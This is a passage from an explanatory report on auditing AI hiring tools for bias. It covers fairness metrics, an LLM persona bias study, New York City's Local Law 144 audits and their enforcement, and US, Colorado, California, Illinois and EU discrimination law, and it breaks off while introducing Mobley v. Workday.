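Instead of trying to satisfy every measure, one can ask which ones matter for the decision at hand. Hedden argues that none of the eleven measures, except perhaps calibration, is necessary for fairness. His example involves people in two rooms who flip coins of known bias. In a simplified version, half the coins in room A land heads 90% of the time and half 10% of the time, while in room B the rates are 60% and 40%. The best possible rule predicts heads for coins that favour heads and tails for the rest. Among flips that land tails, this rule is wrong 10% of the time in room A and 40% of the time in room B, even though both rooms have a base rate of 50%. The error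 rates differ only because flips in room B are harder to predict.

According to a reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, this argument does not apply to most machine-learning systems in use. It may also fit hiring poorly because a vendor, unlike someone reading the bias off a coin, can make a group harder to predict by collecting too little data about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more practical test from the philosophers Lazar and Stone. They consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve that accuracy without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. An auditor could apply this test by asking what the vendor had tried.

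The consequences of an error also matter. If a court used COMPAS to offer helpful services rather than to decide who stays in jail, a high false positive rate among Black defendants would no longer look like an injustice to them. *Algorithmic fairness* (2025), an article on regulation, gives a medical example. If one group is more prone to a life-threatening illness, requiring a diagnostic tool to flag both groups equally often would make its predictions less accurate and endanger patients.

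For the hiring tool, the true positive rate is the natural measure for qualified applicants, while precision matters more to the employer. The true positive rate usually has to be estimated, because nobody sees how rejected applicants would have performed. Selection rates do not require that information, which is a strong practical reason to use them as a first check for disparities. They are much weaker evidence about what caused a disparity or whether the vendor should correct it.

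*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) argues for moving from formal to substantive fairness, which means examining the underlying social inequalities as well as the formula. In the example, the employer would ask why only a fifth of group B counts as qualified. If the job description demands a degree that the work does not require, dropping that requirement could narrow the base-rate gap and reduce the conflict between measures.

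### What organisations and standards leave open

Bell and colleagues report that, since the impossibility results appeared, designers of bias audits have often focused on a single metric, and that most methods for correcting bias enforce only one or two. They also say that practitioners are comfortable with approximate equality, but they did not survey any practitioners. Decision aids such as the *Fairness Tree* help teams choose a measure, but Bell and colleagues think teams still need to talk to the people the AI system affects.

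The freedom to choose a fairness measure is easy to abuse. In *It's complicated*, Meding (2025) uses "fairness hacking" to mean picking whichever metric makes a system look fair. The vendor in the example could do this by publishing only its precision and true positive rate. According to *Algorithmic fairness*, US bills in Congress and several states would have required companies to test for algorithmic discrimination but did not define fairness, so a company could pick a measure its system passed and an opponent could pick one it failed.

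European law leaves a similar gap. Meding notes that the AI Act does not define bias. The existing technical standards on bias give an auditor vocabulary and methods more than a verdict:

- ISO/IEC TR 24027 describes ways to measure bias, but it is a technical report and therefore contains no requirements that a tool could fail.
- ISO/IEC TS 12791 covers the treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression, which means sorting cases into categories and predicting numbers. The organisation still has to decide how much bias is unwanted.
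- IEEE 7003, from the engineering association IEEE, sets out a process for identifying and documenting bias, and does not prescribe one fairness measure for every system.

The European draft prEN 18283, listed in the online catalogue AI Standards Hub as "Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems", may go further. For the reasons above, its drafters could hardly impose one measure and threshold on hiring, credit and medical tools alike. They could more reasonably require providers to name their measure and threshold before testing, and to publish the counts of correct and mistaken decisions for each group so that anyone could calculate the measures the provider had left out.

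### Testing language models

These measures work best when a system has a defined task with answers that someone can check. A language model often has neither, because people use the same model for recipes, code and job applications. Meding reports that some researchers apply the usual fairness measures when a language model sorts cases into categories, while others argue that language models cannot produce fair outcomes.

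Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) tested everyday decisions in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*. They had the language model GPT-5.4 play 20 invented characters from each group and choose between two reasonable actions, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. They then compared the groups that chose an action most and least often. Their collection contains 506 scenarios in which choices differed significantly by race, gender identity or political ideology.

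The researchers searched for such scenarios, so the collection does not show how common bias is. When a scenario produced no significant difference, they could have the model write a new one, up to three times. If the model had no bias, four attempts at the usual 5% significance level would produce a false alarm for at most about 19% of the combinations of activity and trait. The researchers tested 804 combinations and kept 506 scenarios, far too many for chance to be the main explanation, but some individual findings are probably flukes.

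Results also depended on the task. In scenarios that offered a formal and an informal way to communicate, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal one 40% of the time, compared with 57% for White, Black and Asian characters. The pattern appeared in 15 of 20 scenarios, so an auditor who tested only one of the other five would have missed it.

A carelessly worded prompt can introduce the stereotype that the auditor is trying to detect. Alexander and colleagues excluded scenarios that hinted at the trait under test. One contrasted "exploring international foods" with "browsing local products", which could link race with foreignness.

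The choice of formula can change how serious a result looks. If 19 of 20 characters in one group and 15 of 20 in another choose to call the nurse, the gap is 20 percentage points and the ratio is 0.79, just below four-fifths. Counting instead the characters who give medicine leaves the gap at 20 points but lowers the ratio to 0.2. Neither action is clearly the favourable outcome, as being hired is in hiring, so the percentage-point gap is the safer measure.

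People may want a smaller gap investigated before a larger one. Alexander and colleagues asked 500 US adults to compare pairs of scenarios and choose which deserved review first. The size of the gap influenced them less than high stakes, broad relevance or a group whose characters all made the same choice. Their judgements also had blind spots. When female characters were more likely than male ones to set off a siren when they met a stranger, one participant objected that the model made women look too fearful, while another found the behaviour realistic.

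The study examined how a model portrays people, which is different from how it ranks them. An employer that uses a language model to screen applications should test the model on that task, using its own prompt and applications that differ only in details suggesting a protected trait. It should run each application several times, because the model may give different answers to the same one, and repeat the test whenever someone changes the prompt or the vendor updates the model.

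## Carrying out a bias audit under New York City's hiring law

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to make employers commission bias audits of commercial hiring software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's early months. *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection issued the detailed rules in April 2023 and began enforcing the law that July. Auditors must calculate impact ratios, but neither the law nor the rules set a minimum ratio.

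### Deciding whether the law covers a tool

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers a tool they use. To be covered, the tool must produce something like a score, ranking or recommendation, and a computer must have worked out at least some of the inputs or their weights. The law therefore doesn't cover a points checklist that a manager wrote by hand.

Whether the law covers a hiring tool depends partly on how much the tool influences decisions. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law applies if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. For example, the law covers a tool whose score has a weight of 40% when an interview and a work sample have 30% each. If all three have equal weight, the law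 doesn't cover the tool unless someone uses its score to overrule the rest. The law could therefore protect an applicant at one employer but not at another that uses the same software.

Early screening counts as an employment decision, even if a person makes the final choice. Searching a database of CVs for people to invite to apply does not, because those people have not applied for a specific job. The law covers a job only if it is based at an office in the city at least part of the time, or is remote but attached to an office there.

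### Appointing the auditor and gathering the data

The employer must make sure that an audit has taken place, but the vendor may arrange it. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city keeps no list of approved auditors. Because the vendor can choose and pay the auditor, the auditor still faces the pressure towards leniency described earlier.

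The auditor must normally use historical data, the records of how the tool assessed real applicants. Some applicants will not have stated their race or sex. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the auditor may not infer the missing details, for instance with software that guesses from names. The auditor leaves these applicants out and reports how many there were.

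Leaving out applicants whose race or sex is unknown can change the result of an audit. In an example in the city's rules, a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.84. The calculation excludes another 250 people because their race or sex is unknown. If 50 of them were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, the true ratio would be about 0.75. Readers could not discover this, because the published summary must include the number of people excluded but not the number of them selected.

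If there are too few historical records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data. The department has not defined the phrase, and it fits poorly here because significance normally describes a difference between groups, not an amount of data. An unbiased tool would rarely produce a significant difference, however many records the auditor had. Without a definition, two competent auditors could easily disagree about whether an employer's records are sufficient.

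The department also requires nothing of the test data except an explanation of where they came from. An auditor could invent 500 male and 500 female applicants with identical careers, and the hiring tool might select them at identical rates. That test would not reveal how the tool's penalty for career gaps affects real women.

### Calculating the ratios

For a tool that selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates impact ratios from each group's selection rate. The auditor does this separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women, but not for age or disability.

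The combinations matter because a disparity may not show up in the simpler tables. In the rules' example of a tool that scores "culture fit", the ratio between women and men is 0.82, but the ratio between Asian women and the highest-scoring groups is 0.33. But the 0.33 figure is based on only 12 Asian women, three of whom scored above the median. A 95% confidence interval for the share scoring above the median runs from about 5% to 57%, so the true rate could be very low or ordinary.

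To limit such noise, the auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the rules' other example, the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American and Alaska Native women. The tool selected seven of the 17 in the sample, for a ratio of 0.79, and selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. Since 17 people are less than 1% of the sample, the auditor could have omitted the ratio. The summary would still have to justify the omission and give the group's size and selection rate, so readers could calculate the ratio themselves.

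The exemption is statistically reasonable for a single audit, but it repeatedly disadvantages the same people. *Null Compliance* found that published audits omitted 20% of impact ratios under it, mostly those for Indigenous groups. Combining several years of data would be a better remedy, if the tool had not changed much over that period.

### How pooling can create or hide a disparity

Vendors often serve many employers, and an auditor can pool those employers' records to get larger groups. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. The rules set no minimum contribution, and the employers need not be hiring for the same type of job.

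Suppose employer X is hiring warehouse staff and selects half of its applicants, while employer Y is hiring lawyers and selects a tenth.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer X | 400 of 800 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 1.0 |
| Employer Y | 20 of 200 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 1.0 |
| Both together | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | 0.43 |

Each employer treats the groups equally, but the pooled ratio is barely half the four-fifths threshold because most of group B applied to the employer that rejects nearly everyone. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The pooled figure correctly shows that members of B got fewer interviews overall, but the tool did not cause that difference.

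Pooling employers' data can also hide discrimination. Suppose employer X selects 100 of 200 applicants from group A (50%) and 280 of 800 from group B (35%), while employer Y selects 80 of 800 from A (10%) and 14 of 200 from B (7%). At both employers, B's selection rate is 0.7 times A's. In the pooled data, however, the rates are 18% for A and 29.4% for B, so the audit would show B as the favoured group and give A a ratio of 0.61.

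An auditor can avoid both errors by comparing applicants only with others who applied to the same employer for similar work. Where the groups are too small for separate ratios, the auditor can calculate how many members of B each employer would have selected at its overall rate, add up the results, and compare the total with the number actually selected. In the first example, the expected total is 180 (100 at X and 80 at Y), which matches the number selected. In the second, it is about 323, but the employers selected only 294. The rules set only minimum requirements, so an auditor may publish this calculation, but an auditor who reports only the misleading pooled ratio also complies. An employer that uses the tool to hire both warehouse staff and lawyers has the same problem within its own data.

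### The trouble with the median

Many tools give applicants a score and leave the employer to set the cutoff. The auditor of such a tool finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates what share of each group scored above it. The auditor then uses these shares instead of selection rates to calculate the impact ratio. This amounts to assuming that the employer accepts the top half of its applicants, which would be unusual for a popular job.

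Filippi, Zannone and colleagues at Holistic AI, a company that carries out such audits, criticised this method in *Local Law 144* (2023) while it was still a proposal. In one of their examples, the scores of two groups both centre on 50, with standard deviations of 5 for group A and 15 for group B. Half of each group scores above 50, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But an employer that interviews only people who score above 60 would select about 25% of group B and 2% of group A, a ratio of 0.09.

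The median method did less badly on real data. Filippi and colleagues examined ten scoring models from a recruitment company, using the records of 77,460 candidates, and compared results at the median with results at the company's actual cut-off. They tested each model separately for sex and ethnicity, which gave 20 comparisons, and the two methods agreed in 16 of them on which groups fell below four-fifths. The median method missed a disparity in three cases and flagged one in another that the actual cut-off did not support. One of the three misses was trivial (0.80 at the median against 0.79 at the cut-off), but in a more serious one, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the cut-off.

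Filippi and colleagues suggest averaging the ratio over all possible cut-offs, or reporting the share of cut-offs at which it stays above 0.8. They accept that the auditor should test the employer's actual cut-off if it is known. The city could have required this for every employer with a fixed cut-off and reserved the averages for those without one. Instead, it kept the median in the final rules, after dropping a plan to compare groups' mean scores.

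### Publishing the results, and what happens if they are bad

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit, or a link to one, in the employment section of its website. The summary includes the date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, their selection or scoring rates, and the impact ratios. It must stay up for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool.

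The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days before using such a tool, that it will do so and which qualities the tool will assess. A general notice on its website is enough. The notice must explain how to ask for an alternative selection process or a reasonable accommodation. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) calls this a right to "opt out", but under the city's rules the employer can refuse an alternative unless another law requires one.

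Local Law 144 does not require an employer to act on a disparity that the audit finds. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.43 can keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it may be breaking federal, state or city discrimination law. The department refers complaints about discrimination to the city's human rights commission. New York's "bias audit" is closer to an evaluation than to an audit because it does not have to end in a pass or fail.

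Penalties apply only to missing audits, summaries and notices. The maximum is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, but notes that the law is unclear on whether violations are also counted per applicant or job posting.

### How many employers comply?

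For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers between 24 October and 9 November 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. After checking the students' findings and emailing the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some will have used no such tool, and others will have decided that the law did not cover theirs. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that do not, and the study's title is its term for this uncertainty. The sample consisted largely of organisations that recruit Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about hiring for shops or warehouses. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer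 sent by email.

The results in the published audits are more suspicious than the small number of audits. Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, though even a fair tool will produce some low ratios in small groups by chance, as the city's own example does. One employer had posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 and taken it down before the study began. In a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed people in the audit industry, some of whom thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would have ratios below 0.8. Several audit firms said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. These are auditors' recollections, not a count, but they are consistent with how few low ratios were published.

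The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that state auditors rechecked the department's review of 32 companies. The department had found one problem, while the state auditors found 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the bias audits, the bias auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Because a company can have more than one violation, the 17 may involve fewer than 17 companies.

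All 32 companies had already published audits, so they were among the most cooperative employers in the city. The Comptroller's figures are therefore little help in estimating how many other employers ignored the law, but they are useful for judging how well the department checked compliance. According to DLA Piper, the department's staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which was available to help.

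The complaints system worked no better. State auditors made test calls to 311, the city's information line, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Complaints would be hard to file even if the line were well run, because the department asks complainants for the name and type of the tool. Rejected applicants are unlikely to know either, and the notices employers must send do not have to name the tool.

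### Which explanation fits the evidence?

The narrow definition is probably a major reason why so few employers have posted audits. Of the 391 employers, 26 answered the researchers' emails, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that employers can properly take this position as long as human managers play the predominant role in decisions. But 26 replies are too few for a reliable estimate, and an employer that was breaking the law would be unlikely to admit it.

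Incentives, unlike a narrow definition, can explain why an employer would pay for an audit and then hide it. Publishing a ratio below 0.8 gives rejected applicants and federal regulators evidence for a discrimination case, which could cost far more than the city's fines. Since the law offers employers no protection in return for publishing, a lawyer might reasonably expect silence to cost less. Employers with good results have much less to lose by publishing, which would explain why the published ratios look so good.

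Weak enforcement further reduces the risk of staying silent. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the City Council that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources when the law passed, and took an "education-first" approach. *Null Compliance* partly blames the law itself, saying it gives the department no power to investigate without a complaint. The state auditors concluded that proactive enforcement was allowed, and the law's text supports them, since it lets the city go to court over any violation and does not mention complaints.

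Stricter enforcement would expose hidden audits and correct faulty ones, but it would not reach employers that stay outside the law by giving a tool slightly less weight, or make anyone replace a biased tool. *Null Compliance* recommends covering any system that reduces applicants' data to a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. It also recommends a central repository for audits and possibly a minimum impact ratio. The wider definition would do the most good, because employers could no longer decide whether the law applies to them. A minimum ratio is riskier while auditors can still pool unlike jobs, because employers X and Y in the first example would fail despite treating both groups equally.

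### What the city changed in 2026

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, more use of the technology office, and interviews and demonstrations of tools. It would not research why complaints were so rare, create a process for finding violations without complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations that state auditors had identified. It also said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is not very reassuring given how much its own review had missed.

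Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has since become the department's commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client note, reports a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In a speech around the start of October, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment decision tools and other algorithmic tools affect employees.

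The audit duties appear unchanged since 2023. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, August 2026) lists the same requirements that employers faced then, and still describes tighter enforcement as a possibility if the department follows the Comptroller's advice.

A small investigation could settle much of the argument about why so few audits are public. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. The department could pick 100 employers at random from those with no audit on their websites and ask each which tools it uses, how much weight it gives them and whether it has ever paid for a bias audit.

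## Meeting discrimination law in several jurisdictions

New York City's audit law requires an employer to publish a hiring tool's impact ratio, but not to act on a low one. Any duty to change the tool must come from discrimination law, which differs between jurisdictions. Suppose the hiring tool recommends 60 of 200 men (30%) and 42 of 200 women (21%), for an impact ratio of 0.7, and that most of the difference arises because the tool marks down applicants with career gaps.

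| | Does 0.7 alone create a duty? | Who has to justify it | Main defence | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | No, but it can support a claim | The employer, or a vendor acting as its agent | The practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | Applicants and the federal agency |
| Colorado, from 1 January 2027 | No; notice and review duties apply whatever the ratio | Employer and vendor, with liability divided by fault | Whatever existing state discrimination law allows | The attorney general under the new law; applicants under older discrimination law |
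| California | No, but it can support a claim | The employer, or a vendor acting as its agent | Business necessity; bias testing counts as evidence | Applicants and the state's civil rights agency |
| Illinois | No; a notice duty applies whatever the ratio | The employer | None listed in the AI provision; courts usually borrow federal tests | Applicants and the state's human rights agency |
| European Union | No, but it can shift the burden of proof | The employer | A legitimate aim, pursued by appropriate and necessary means | Applicants in national courts; regulators under the AI Act |

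### The three steps of a US disparate impact claim

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the ban can also cover unintentional exclusion. The company had required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers. Congress wrote this doctrine into the statute in 1991.

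The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that wants to narrow the doctrine, describes three steps in a claim that reaches summary judgment or trial:

1. The applicant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. Here that is the penalty for career gaps. If nobody can separate the elements of a decision process for analysis, which is a real possibility with a complex model, the statute lets the court treat the whole process as one practice.
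2. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity, for instance because career gaps predict performance.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact. Suppose the tool finds just as many good workers without the penalty and its impact ratio rises to 0.85. The employer would then have little excuse for keeping the penalty.

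The four-fifths rule applies only to the first step. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978 and which also explain how employers can validate a test. Courts can disregard the rule, and they often ask whether chance could explain the gap. With 200 men and 200 women, a tool that treated both alike would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time, just under the usual 5% threshold. With 100 of each and the same selection rates, it would do so about 14% of the time, so a ratio of 0.7 would be much weaker evidence.

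Age claims fall under a separate statute, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects people aged 40 and over. Employers can defend themselves more easily under this Act, because they only have to show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

Whatever the ratio, the employer may not correct it by adding points to women's scores, because the 1991 amendments forbid adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex. Removing the career-gap penalty for everyone is the safer remedy.

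### What federal agencies have changed since April 2025

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC has also deleted guidance on how to assess adverse impact in hiring algorithms. Several formal changes followed the order:

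- In December 2025, the Justice Department rescinded parts of its regulations under Title VI, a separate law covering organisations that receive federal money, because that statute does not mention unintentional effects.
- In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel declared the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact unconstitutional. The EEOC withdrew its guidance on voluntary affirmative action three weeks later.
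- In October, the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records, as reported by Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.
- In December, it voted 2–1 to stop collecting employers' demographic data, which it had used for six decades to look for signs of discrimination (Hsu (2026), in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*).

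The Uniform Guidelines will probably be rescinded next. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposed rescission has gone to the White House for review. According to an article in the National Law Review, final action is projected for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and the EEOC does not expect the change to affect other agencies' use of the guidelines. Employers could still apply the four-fifths rule, but they could no longer assume that the EEOC regards a selection-rate ratio of 0.7 as a warning sign.

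None of these steps amends Title VII. The law firm Husch Blackwell reminds employers in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) that the Justice Department's opinion does not bind federal courts, that applicants can still sue, and that states can enforce their own laws. The retreat mostly shifts the cost of a case to applicants. An agency could have used its investigative powers to examine an employer's hiring records, but an applicant has to find a lawyer and sue to get them. Losing the demographic reports matters less for hiring tools, because the reports counted a company's workers, not the applicants it rejected.

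### The arguments over the doctrine

The administration's main argument is that employers who can lose a lawsuit over unequal results will make decisions by race to avoid one. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others and it feared a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court held that discarding them was itself unlawful disparate treatment. The Office of Legal Counsel concludes that the government may not pressure employers into making decisions by race. It adds that nearly every job qualification disadvantages some group, so employers constantly face the threat of a suit.

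It would therefore treat disparate impact as a way of uncovering likely intentional discrimination. Selection procedures would be presumed job-related, and only those with "no plausible job-relatedness" could create liability. Applicants would have to support their claim of causation from the start, and any alternative they proposed would have to serve the employer equally well, including on cost. The opinion relies partly on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court read a voting-rights provision in a similar way.

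This reading would make it much easier to defend poor tools, such as the certified one described earlier that was hardly better than chance. An employer would struggle to justify such a tool as a business necessity under the traditional test, but under the narrower one it could argue that the tool helped slightly and that this was enough.

Former EEOC leaders, including two former chairs, published a rebuttal on 1 July, which Husch Blackwell summarises. They argue that since 1964 the statute has also prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities, wording that does not depend on motive. They object that the opinion relies on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined, and that it offers no evidence that employers are making race-based decisions under pressure. They also call the doctrine "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers check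 automated systems for unjustified barriers. This last point is especially strong for machine learning, because a model can learn from past hiring records to penalise career gaps without anyone wanting to exclude women. A claim that required proof of intent would then usually fail.

The text of the statute better supports the former officials' argument. In 1989 the Supreme Court ruled that applicants bore the burden of persuasion on business justification. Congress overrode that ruling in 1991 and required the employer to "demonstrate" business necessity, and a presumption in the employer's favour would undo much of that change. The worry about incentives is more serious, because an employer watching its impact ratios could be tempted to select by group. But the law already forbids that, and an employer with a low ratio can check whether the criterion suspected of causing it predicts anything.

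The Office of Legal Counsel regards even a neutral change, such as dropping a criterion, as intentional discrimination if the employer's purpose was to alter the racial balance. An employer that drops a criterion would therefore be wise to record how poorly the criterion predicted performance, as well as how the ratio changed.

### Colorado's two laws

In 2024, Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law on AI in important decisions. Its AI Act required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination in areas including jobs, housing, education and health care. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme and complete impact assessments, and companies had to report any discrimination they discovered to the attorney general. The Act also gave standards some legal weight, because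 a company that found and cured a violation had a defence if it otherwise followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001.

The law would have required someone to look for the 0.7 ratio. It set no threshold, but an employer that found such a ratio in its impact assessment and did nothing would have had trouble claiming that it took reasonable care.

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act with stated reservations, and it never took effect. It was due to start in February 2026. Legislators tried and failed to amend it in the regular session of 2025, and in a special session that August they could agree only to postpone it to the end of June 2026.

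In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's law, arguing that parts of it violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection. The Justice Department moved to intervene. The equal-protection argument resembles the federal argument against Title VII guidelines, which is that a company required to prevent unequal outcomes has a reason to take race and sex into account. Colorado had also exempted the use of AI to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. This gave challengers a more direct argument, because the state appeared to tolerate some group preferences and not others.

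The legislature replaced the Act before the dispute ended. Polis signed the new law, SB 26-189, on 14 May, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from a privacy group that supports state regulation, notes that the bill removed many of the provisions xAI had challenged and could make some or all of its claims moot. The new law drops the duty of care, the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general.

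DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) describes the requirements that remain. The employer must tell applicants beforehand that it uses the tool. If the outcome is adverse, it must explain the tool's role and offer meaningful human review. The vendor must give the employer documentation on the tool's limitations, risks, training data and proper use. Existing discrimination law applies to both. Liability is divided according to relative fault, and neither can use an indemnity clause to escape responsibility. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, and must offer a chance to correct violations that can be corrected and are neither knowing nor repeated.

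These rights help individuals more than groups. If the tool rejects a woman, she can ask a person to reconsider her application, and the reviewer may see that her career gap is irrelevant. But the reviewer judges only her application, and nobody has to compare 200 men with 200 women, so the employer might never learn that its ratio is 0.7. EPIC also criticises the exemptions for many industries that are likely to use such tools.

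### California and Illinois

California applies its general job discrimination law, the Fair Employment and Housing Act, to automated hiring, and regulations in force since October 2025 explain how. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years, and a court can consider whether a company tested for bias, how good and recent the testing was, what it found and how the company responded. The regulations do not require testing, but an employer that found a ratio of 0.7, investigated the career-gap penalty and removed it would be in a much better position than one that never tested.

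California's privacy rules add separate duties from 1 January 2027, the day Colorado's new law takes effect. California's rules cover a tool only if it substantially replaces human decision-making, whereas Colorado's law covers any tool that materially influences the decision. An employer that gives a tool's score a 40% weight would probably fall under Colorado's law but not California's rules. California lets people opt out of covered tools unless the business offers an appeal to a human.

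An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective 1 January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in hiring, even unintentionally, and from using postcodes as a stand-in for protected traits. Employers must also tell applicants that they use AI. Bloomberg Law's *AI Hiring Compliance Is a Patchwork and Leaves Big Employer Gaps* (2026) mentions "certain testing requirements" in Illinois, but the amendment does not prescribe a test method or a minimum ratio. Because the amendment covers discriminatory effects, applicants could fall back on it if federal courts ever accept the administration's narrower reading of Title VII.

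### Indirect discrimination and the EU's AI Act

EU equality law consists mainly of directives that member states have written into national law. In employment, they prohibit discrimination based on sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion would put members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can objectively justify the criterion as an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

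The word "would" sometimes lets an applicant challenge a criterion before anyone has the statistics. The career-gap penalty is a good candidate for such a challenge because its effect on women is well known. A ratio of 0.7 strengthens the case, but no EU rule makes it conclusive.

The burden of proof also shifts in Europe. Once the applicant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. The justification test then combines the second and third US steps. If a tool without the penalty works equally well, the employer will find it hard to prove that the penalty is necessary. In the United States, the applicant has to prove that such an alternative exists.

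Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice help people who cannot find out how a system works. In *Danfoss* (1989), the court required an employer with a totally opaque pay system to prove that it did not discriminate, once women had shown that they earned less than men on average. In *Meister* (2012), it held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whom the employer had hired, but that an employer's refusal to disclose anything could count towards a presumption of discrimination. An employer that discloses nothing because its vendor won't provide the information therefore takes a considerable risk.

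The AI Act adds duties for the vendor. From December 2027, Article 10 will require providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The vendor of the hiring tool would have to check whether its historical data taught the model to penalise career gaps, but it would not have to reach any particular ratio. Applicants will be able to complain to a regulator and, in many cases, obtain an explanation from the employer, but the Act does not give them a claim for damages.

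Testing for racial bias is also difficult because EU data protection law generally prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, health, religion or sexual orientation. The original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems that needed such data to detect and correct bias. The July 2026 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, extends this exception to deployers and to other AI systems. A company may use the data only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would be inadequate. It must restrict access to the data, not share them with other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

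Companies never needed the exception to compare groups by sex or age, because neither is a specially protected category. For ethnicity, the exception removes a legal obstacle, but applicants may still decline to answer. The ban on sharing could also hinder outside audits. An auditor may have to watch the vendor run the test and work from group totals, which makes it harder to check how the vendor classified people.

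### When a vendor answers for discrimination

Vendors accused of discrimination commonly reply that they only supply software and that their customers decide whom to hire. *Mobley v. Workday* is the leading US test of that defence. In 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday instead of the employers that used its software. He alleges that those employers rejected him for more than 100 jobs. One rejection arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

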